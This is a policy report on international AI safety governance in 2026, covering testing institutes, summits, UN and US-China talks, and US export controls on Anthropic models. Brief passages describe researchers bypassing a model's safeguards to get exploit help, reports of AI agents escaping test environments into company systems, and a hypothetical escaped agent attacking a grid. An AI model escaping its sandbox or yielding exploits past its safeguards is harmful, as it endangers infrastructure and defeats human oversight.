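The guidance draws heavily on American work. It says it builds "most notably" on NIST AI 800-2, CAISI's guide to automated benchmark tests, which NIST had issued as a draft for public comment. It refers to the draft about ten times and takes three principles of test design from it: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. It also recommends British and Singaporean testing software. CAISI wrote much of the material that the Network's other members now work from, though it may no longer lead the Network.

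The guidance leaves out many of the tests that matter most for safety: attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of how likely a model is to misbehave, and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous things. It mostly leaves agents to other publications, although UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says members plan to give agents particular attention next.

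The shared guidance also excludes the interpretation of results, which was one of the Network's four founding priorities. Two institutes that follow the guidance should get similar scores for the same model but may still disagree about whether the score is alarming. In a companion paper, France's institute argued that evaluators with limited resources should first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change it. The shared guidance does not settle these questions for governments.

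### The restrictions on CAISI

A month before the Seoul meeting, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. The Wall Street Journal reported this on 9 June 2026, citing unnamed sources, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises its account. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump had signed a week earlier. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the pause. The officials were worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

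A good argument for some secrecy is that a detailed report on how a model breaks into computer systems could help attackers. Canada's institute has similarly argued for withholding dangerous material while publishing as much as possible about methods. But the reported instruction covered CAISI's public reports in general, which is much broader than removing sensitive details.

Under the executive order, the Treasury and two security agencies are to develop a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios on 26 June that the order lets the head of the National Security Agency decide when to share its assessments with developers and researchers. Budd supported the security agencies' involvement but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that CAISI's public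 reports on the Chinese model DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

CAISI still published some findings. In July it and the British institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks. Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited this assessment in an August letter to Lutnick. But Khanna complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration had asked for them in its own AI Action Plan.

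The joint assessment shows that the United States and Britain continue to cooperate outside the Network's group tests. Their institutes have agreed to share research and testing, and the US-British technology deal of 2025 provides for further work. Britain has more to offer the United States than most members because its institute is larger and has its own access to leading models. Kenya or Australia could not easily replace the Network with a similar bilateral arrangement.

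CAISI is small for the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives CAISI's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. The AP figure is probably lower because it seems to count only the regular appropriation. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million.

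Transformer also found that OpenAI and Anthropic, in documents published with their latest models, credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none, though CAISI may report its findings privately. CAISI still has respected specialists, and in May 2026 it signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also leads an inter-agency group that tests AI for national security dangers, and that group was still growing in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

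The center has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*) and was still acting director in November.

On 29 September Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By October CAISI's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

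The center's independence is also in question. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. In November the AP, citing two former officials, said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office and that the center had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

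In June 2026 a House committee considered the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. The bill would make it harder for an administration to sideline the center, but developers would still have no duty to act on its findings.

The loss of published American results matters more for the Network than the changes of name and director. The members agreed in San Diego that evaluations should be transparent and repeatable. Most leading developers are American, and if the US government classifies what it learns about their models, the other nine members will have less to check their own results against.

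### Who decides after a test?

Suppose the British institute finds that an unreleased American model can break into the control systems of a power grid. The Network's work would help the institute measure that ability, record the evidence and explain how sure it is. Australia's testers, if they had access to the model, could repeat the test and expect a similar result. This is useful because governments are unlikely to agree on how to respond to a model if they disagree about what it can do.

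But the members have not set a score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. The British institute would not have to warn the EU or Kenya, and the Network could not ask the developer to wait. The developer would decide whether to release the model, unless a government or the EU used its own legal powers to intervene.

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to two models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested at least one of them a few days earlier, but that its findings had little influence. Presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders fought over the decision. The order affected users in every other member country, but the Network's mission statement gave their governments no right to be consulted.

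## What has happened to the AI summits and the talks at the UN?

Only leaders and ministers, not testing specialists, can promise that their governments will consult each other before restricting a model. They discuss AI at a series of summits, at the G7 and at the United Nations. Since February 2025, the US government has declined to endorse most of the safety texts from these meetings, although none was legally binding. Other governments have written new texts without it. In 2026, the US also opened its own talks with China on AI risks.

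### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight governments and the EU signed its declaration, including the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. The signatories saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic" harm from AI, Computer Weekly reported, and were especially concerned about cyber security and biotechnology. They also mentioned the danger of losing control of a system that did not behave as people intended. They agreed that these dangers existed, but the declaration set no limits on anyone.

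The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, was more practical. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, the signatories listed what an assessment of a frontier model might consider, such as its capabilities, safeguards, resistance to attack and foreseeable misuses. They also wanted their safety institutes to share evaluation data and make their testing guidelines compatible. The Network later took on this work. The United States signed, but China attended without signing. The ministers planned to propose thresholds for severe risks in time for the next summit, but that summit's statement contained none.

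Sixteen companies made their own commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, stating the level at which a model's risk would become intolerable and how the company would keep the risk below it. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or release the model. The leading American developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, published frameworks. Several other signatories missed the deadline, and the summits had no procedure for dealing with them.

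California law now requires the largest developers to publish these safety frameworks, and the EU's code of practice requires one from signatories that develop the most advanced models. One of the summits' most useful results therefore depends partly on the kind of rules the White House opposes.

France changed the focus of the AI summits in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which dealt more with access and energy use than with dangerous capabilities. It only noted the promises companies had made in Seoul. The United States declined to sign after Vance's speech against excessive regulation. Britain also declined, officially because the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address national security.

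A year later in New Delhi, Kratsios said that AI could not lead to a brighter future if it was "subject to bureaucracies and centralized control". The White House release on the summit combines this message with offers to developing countries, including technical volunteers from the Peace Corps and a new World Bank fund for AI adoption. The offer closest to safety was an initiative by CAISI and NIST on secure standards for AI agents.

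The release does not mention the summit's final declaration, but the United States was one of more than 80 countries that endorsed it, along with Britain and China. The declaration favours wide access to AI, economic growth and "secure and trusted" systems, and lists voluntary projects such as a shared collection of safety tools.

| Summit | Who signed | United States | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
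| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 governments and the EU | Signed | Recognition of severe risks from frontier models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 governments and the EU | Signed | Risk criteria; cooperation among safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Declined | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | Signed | Access to AI, growth and voluntary projects |

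The United States does sign some multilateral texts on AI. It signed the declaration in New Delhi, though not the one in Paris. Neither text created any legal duties, so their subject matter probably explains the different decisions. The New Delhi declaration was about spreading AI, which suited a delegation that had come to sell it. The Paris text used the language of inclusion and sustainability, which the administration was removing from its own policies.

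The signature is weak evidence of American interest in safety, though. The summits gained signatories partly because their declarations required less, and by 2026 a government could sign without accepting any new idea about handling dangerous models. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027 and will have to decide whether to return to the unfinished work on thresholds.

### The International AI Safety Report

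The governments at Bletchley Park also commissioned a scientific review of AI risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs it. More than 100 experts write the review, with support from about 30 countries and international organisations. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as job losses. It describes the evidence without recommending policies.

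The United States backed the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report in January 2025. It declined to back the second, published in February 2026 shortly before the New Delhi summit, as the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, confirmed. American scientists still contributed, so the loss was mainly political. Ministers in other countries who rely on the report can no longer say that the government of the leading AI power accepts it as a common starting point.

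Opposition to regulation explains this refusal less well than it explains the one in Paris, because a government can accept that a model might help someone build a biological weapon and still oppose a law on testing it. Four months later, American officials were worried about that kind of misuse when they told CAISI to pause its public reports.

The report still has some influence, including in China. Its three categories of risk now appear in Chinese AI law, according to Tanner and colleagues' summary of a July 2026 discussion among AI policy specialists. The participants disagreed about whether Chinese leaders would take catastrophic risks seriously before seeing much more powerful systems.

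### The United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to every member state. The resolution excludes military uses of AI from both. The United States did not force a vote, but its tone changed within a month.

On 24 September 2025, the day before the dialogue's formal launch, the Security Council debated AI. Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI and called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation". CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes the United States as alone in pushing back and opposed to "any and all" multilateral initiatives on AI governance. The first Trump administration, by contrast, endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020.

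CSIS was right about the isolation, but "any and all" overstates the US position. CAISI hosted the Network in San Diego ten weeks after the speech, and the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration five months after the speech. Kratsios's words fit the narrower position that governments may compare methods and sign general statements, but no international body may direct them.

In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against them, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The American representative called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The panel can only publish reports and cannot regulate American companies, but the United States apparently feared what the reports might lead to.

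Bengio chairs the panel together with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. They presented its first report in July and left out policy recommendations, which they thought would politicise the evidence. Leaving them out answers part of the American objection. But the panel argues in the report that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act, and a reader could easily take that as a reason to regulate early.

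According to Tanner and colleagues, the report also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. The panel also documented links between chatbots' tendency to flatter users and severe harm to mental health.

The American position matters because an agreement without the United States would leave out about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers. China has about 15 per cent, so an agreement without either country would cover only about a tenth.

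The first session of the Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States had stayed away from the launch in September 2025 but took part in this session at working level. It sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, who spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom.

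The disagreement in Geneva extended beyond Washington and Brussels. During six months of consultations, the UN received more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups outside government ranked safety first, while governments ranked capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack their own computers, skills and institutions. A minister whose country has no large data centre may reasonably care more about access to AI than about how a Californian laboratory tests it. Governments in this position are therefore receptive to both the American and Chinese offers of technology.

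Some of the specialists Tanner and colleagues heard from saw Geneva as the first real chance for developing countries to shape global AI governance, while others found the discussion abstract. The dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so its members have little time to make it more concrete. The specialists agreed that any such forum would have a better chance of succeeding if the United States engaged with it.

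American companies have been more willing to take part than their government. Microsoft and Meta spoke at the launch that the United States skipped, although Meta urged other countries to follow the White House's action plan. In July 2026 executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic joined the AI for Good Global Commission, a body of about 44 members that also includes heads of state. Its first priority is bringing AI to the 2.2 billion people still offline, which requires no regulation of the companies and may bring them customers.

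### The G7's reporting framework

The G7 is a small group of wealthy democracies, and the United States has more influence there than in the General Assembly. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Developers can report publicly on how they follow the code by answering a common set of questions, such as how they identify risks and test their models. The OECD publishes the answers but doesn't check whether they are true. A developer that reports nothing faces no penalty.

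The G7's digital ministers updated these questions in May 2026. The new version draws on more sources of data, and officials are encouraging companies to describe accidents using the OECD's existing classification of AI incidents. A shared classification would help because companies' totals cannot be compared if one reports every blocked hacking attempt and another reports only successful attacks.

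The leaders left the process out of the nine declarations they adopted in Évian in June. Besides child safety, their AI discussions covered supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about incidents. There is no public evidence that the United States blocked a reference to the process. The leaders may have been more interested in the AI executives' offer of common standards.

Still, the omission matters because the framework is voluntary and companies answer its questions partly to please governments. The framework also has a practical advantage over most of the texts in this dispute, because American developers already use it and the Chamber of Commerce supports the code behind it.

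### The call for mandatory testing

By September 2026, AI models had broken out of tests and into the systems of real companies. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, responded with a short appeal to other leaders. The text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) refers to these incidents and makes three requests:

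- **Companies** should adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to trusted evaluation.
- **UN members** should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

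The signatories at the launch on 21 September came from 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. The call remained open to others, and the version the Dutch government published the next day listed leaders and ministers from 21 countries. Besides the United States and China, Stanciuc lists Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed.

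The wording is less firm than the headlines about it. The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" testing but did not promise laws requiring it. They also did not say who would choose the evaluators or what would happen if a model failed. The Commission could sign the text easily because the AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. Australia and Singapore would need new laws to make testing compulsory.

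Many of the signatories are also American partners. At least six of the 20 countries belong to Pax Silica, and Bahrain and the UAE signed the AI Opportunity statement three months before they signed the call. They evidently saw no conflict between "pro-growth" regulation and the testing of frontier models. Some governments may also sign whatever text a friendly country proposes, since neither document requires anything of the governments that support it.

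### The Paris Declaration

France brought governments and developers together in November to agree on a more detailed text. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments that signed on 9 November: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but the US government did not.

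The declaration is the closest leaders have come to connecting the summits with the Network's technical work. It names the Network as a way to make evaluation results easier to compare. The signatories plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, covering cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control. They agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, except for sensitive details, and to build a public repository for them.

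Developers themselves committed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to maintain ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. They were more careful about outside evaluation, which they will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already admits evaluators on its own terms may not have to change anything.

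Governments promised protected channels for whistleblowers. All the signatories want to share timely information about serious incidents, but they agreed only to explore whether a permanent mechanism would help.

The declaration cites the companies' Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Five of the nine companies on the Paris list had also signed in Seoul, but Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI signed in Seoul and are not on the Paris list. This is a serious gap because Google develops some of the world's most capable models. The new text also omits the boldest idea from Seoul, that a company should decide in advance which risks would make it stop.

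Even so, a substantial group of governments is behind these efforts. Of the Network's ten members, all but South Korea and the United States are on the Finnish president's launch list or the Paris list. Britain, France and Japan stayed out of the September call but joined the November declaration, perhaps because it does not mention a new international institution.

The American government still has power over the result, even with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft taking part. These companies do most of their work in the United States, so the government could forbid them to give foreign evaluators access to a model, whatever their chief executives signed in Paris.

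### China's organisation

China has responded to the American retreat from the UN by presenting itself as the defender of international cooperation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted it that autumn at the summit of APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies. The United States skipped the summit's leaders' meeting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the organization.

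It focuses mainly on development. Chinese officials describe it as a platform, rather than an exclusive club, that will help countries build their own AI capacity and narrow what they call the intelligence gap. At the same conference, China's planning agency published an action plan in eight areas, including computing, open technology and security governance. Xi also called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

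Tanner and colleagues' specialists noted that the organisation had no Western members, few African ones and few high-level signatories, and described it as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. In their view, China has done more for other countries' AI capacity by releasing models that anyone can download. These models are useful to governments that cannot afford American ones, but no later safety agreement can restrict them once they have been released.

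The Chinese project competes with Pax Silica for the loyalty of countries that need technology, though a country can join both. Kazakhstan has done so, and its president also signed the September call for control of frontier models. The Chinese project does not compete directly with the Network, because its founders have not offered to test frontier models together.

China also has an interest in how other countries see its contest with the United States. It supports decisions by consensus at the UN, where it has many allies, and CSIS argues that common standards developed this way would dilute American influence. Chinese support for safety rules may still be sincere, but Beijing gives up little by supporting rules that Washington is certain to refuse.

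### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US government has been more willing to discuss AI risks one-on-one with China. Talks on safeguards began in May 2026, and Trump and Xi formalized them when they met at the White House in September. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at that meeting while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments still announced two arrangements.

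The United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, and wanted it to meet by November. Some people have compared the channel to the Cold War telephone hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account of the agreement was a single page with few details, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

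Such a channel could be valuable. Suppose an American company's agent escapes its test environment and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from the United States and might take it for a military attack. A quick message from Washington could explain the accident and help the Chinese stop the agent. But the official in Washington would need to know that an escaped agent counts as an incident and have permission to admit that an American model had caused one. The two governments have published no rules on either point.

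Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparations for the incident channel, told CNBC afterwards that the leaders had agreed on the military use of AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said they had agreed that people should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then spoke of "major military actions", a much narrower category that might not include a drone's selection of a single vehicle as its target.

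The Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting is vaguer. It says that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, and that Trump called for cooperation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the account describes no specific safety mechanism. It is unclear whether the dialogue met in November as planned. The main evidence for the agreement on military decisions is therefore Bessent's description. The agreement would extend a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

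On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump told the APEC leaders that he opposed international regulation of AI. Reports of his exact words differ. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate it. *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (IANS, 2026), citing White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". The first version fits better with what his officials have said since 2025, and *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) also interprets his remarks as opposition to global rules. In the same remarks, he called AI "almost completely good" but said that people had to be "very careful in managing those bad elements".

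The talks with China show that Washington accepts some safety diplomacy. A government that cared only about winning would not set up a channel for telling its main competitor about its accidents. Bessent told CNBC that the countries' rivalry had nothing to do with keeping a human involved in major military operations. The talks continued even though the Commerce Department moved that same week to tighten limits on China's access to advanced chips.

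The United States seems willing to discuss AI dangers that threaten national security, preferably with one government at a time, but resists any process that could lead to an international authority over American developers. This explains its vote against the UN panel, its absence from the September call and its agreement with Beijing. It explains less well why the United States refused to back the International AI Safety Report, which had no authority over anyone and covered many of the dangers that Bessent was discussing with China.

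The preference for bilateral talks also leaves other countries out. If an American AI agent broke into a hospital in Nairobi, the channel between the United States and China would not help Kenya, although Kenya's president signed the call for shared incident reports.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami. Britain then takes over the G20 presidency, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to broker a global agreement on AI. A G20 agreement would cover nearly all of the world's frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so Burnham would need the approval of Trump, who promised in November to oppose global rules.

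## What controls does Washington place on its own advanced AI?

While urging other governments not to regulate AI, the Trump administration set up a system in 2026 to review American models before release. It also used export law to bar foreigners from two of the most capable models for 18 days. Both measures mainly address the danger that people will use AI to break into computer systems.

### Executive Order 14409

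Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation" and then sets out a procedure for models that are unusually good at hacking. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work.

These agencies first develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and choose a threshold. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model reaches the threshold, which would make it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

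The 30 days come before release to the partners, not to the public. If a developer planned to give a model to partners such as banks and power companies on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government could have it from 1 September. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "preview of the preview". An earlier version of the order reportedly allowed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after lobbying, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

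The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. It sets no penalty for developers that refuse to take part. Its benchmark measures only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its deadline at the start of August but declined to publish it. The order classifies the benchmark and threshold, but not the framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official who said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller laboratories complained about the secrecy.

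Public knowledge of the framework comes mainly from unnamed people who described it to Axios for its *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access.

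The framework excludes open models. This is a strange gap in a system for checking models before release, because a developer cannot recall published weights.

### Reviews in practice

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in September that the administration had reviewed the company's Astra model. He said the process was voluntary but "we of course did it", according to Axios' *EU tech chief*. The government has not published its findings. In late June, before the framework existed, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request.

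CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has separate voluntary agreements with developers. Agreements signed in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let it evaluate models before release and research their capabilities, according to Foxxe Labs' *Government Pre-Release AI Model Testing*. Tech Jacks Solutions counts five laboratories with such agreements. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, so the agreements can cover dangers that the order's benchmark leaves out, but they too depend on developers' consent.

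### The directive to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department showed that it could act without a developer's consent. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations defending their computer systems.

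Amazon researchers bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The finding reached the government, and on the evening of 12 June Commerce sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

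Anthropic later tested several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that these models found the same flaws and that all of them could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The company had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is right, the directive denied Canadians and Germans an ability they could get from a Chinese competitor.

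Commerce imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect at once, without public comment. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes the use of export controls on AI models and on access to them as unprecedented.

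*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, finds the legal basis for the Commerce Department's ban uncertain. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet applied the ban to all foreigners. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

It is harder to say whether answering a question over the internet counts as an export. Export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But a Fable user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code. The government could reply that a foreign company can train a copy of the model on a very large number of its answers, which is known as distillation. The essay counters that the rule on releases to foreigners in the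 United States does not cover ordinary software in compiled form, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Lawfare, a legal publication, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal framework "facially plausible". Legion, a legal AI start-up whose developers in Canada had lost access, sued on 23 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which left open whether it could legally impose them on the next model.

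The controls ended in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of trusted American partners and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide the next day.

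By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work with its testers, and computing power. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic described its promises as part of a longer collaboration, but it made them after the government had shut down its best products. RUSI concludes that Washington can also order companies to provide what they now offer voluntarily.

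### Allies without access

In early June, after weeks of negotiations, Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost that access within days because of the directive, according to Chatham House. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, replied that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). By September the EU had access to Anthropic's most powerful model (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026).

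The ban also applied to foreign testers. The UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but the directive made no exception for it, so its British testers could no longer legally check whether Anthropic had fixed any weaknesses they had helped find.

Companies had no time to prepare for the directive. A British lawyer told SC Media UK that chip controls, by contrast, usually set out restrictions in advance, so that firms can write contracts around them. Kerry (2026) argues in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the directive undermined the administration's own campaign to sell American AI abroad. Kerry was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden revealed American internet surveillance in 2013, and recalls that foreign customers responded by looking for other suppliers.

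The G7 leaders met in Évian three days after the directive and discussed exempting "trusted partners" from the ban, according to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). A diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). President Macron of France led talks on the idea with other leaders and technology executives (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)).

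The leaders announced no such scheme. In a joint statement, they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). The end of the ban removed the immediate need for an exemption, but in August it was still unclear whether foreign governments could become trusted partners under the American framework.

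Access remained uneven after the ban. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to the British institute for testing, although American organisations had received it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites the Financial Times for this. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also lacked access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Both articles attribute the decision to Anthropic, and no export control on the model is publicly known.

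A paper from the University of Surrey advises governments to negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Such guarantees would give an ally someone to complain to but might not provide much security, since Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain three months after signing it.

### The EU's plan for testing and access

The European Commission responded in July with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which it observes that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice already have to use qualified outside evaluators and pass any reports to the AI Office. The evaluation capacity planned for 2027 would give them the option of a European evaluator.

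The Commission also promised a "blueprint" for access by the end of 2026. It would set criteria for which European authorities, infrastructure operators and researchers should get models with advanced hacking abilities, and how they must protect them. It would also include emergency measures in case a developer or "a third-country authority" withdrew access, as had happened in June.

The blueprint will create no new duties for developers, and the action plan has no legal force, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The EU therefore also relies on persuasion to get early access, and it has less influence than Washington over companies based in California. Hungary has proposed a stronger measure, which would place EU safety teams inside the laboratories.

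### Binding laws in the states

The binding rules on frontier models in the United States are state laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

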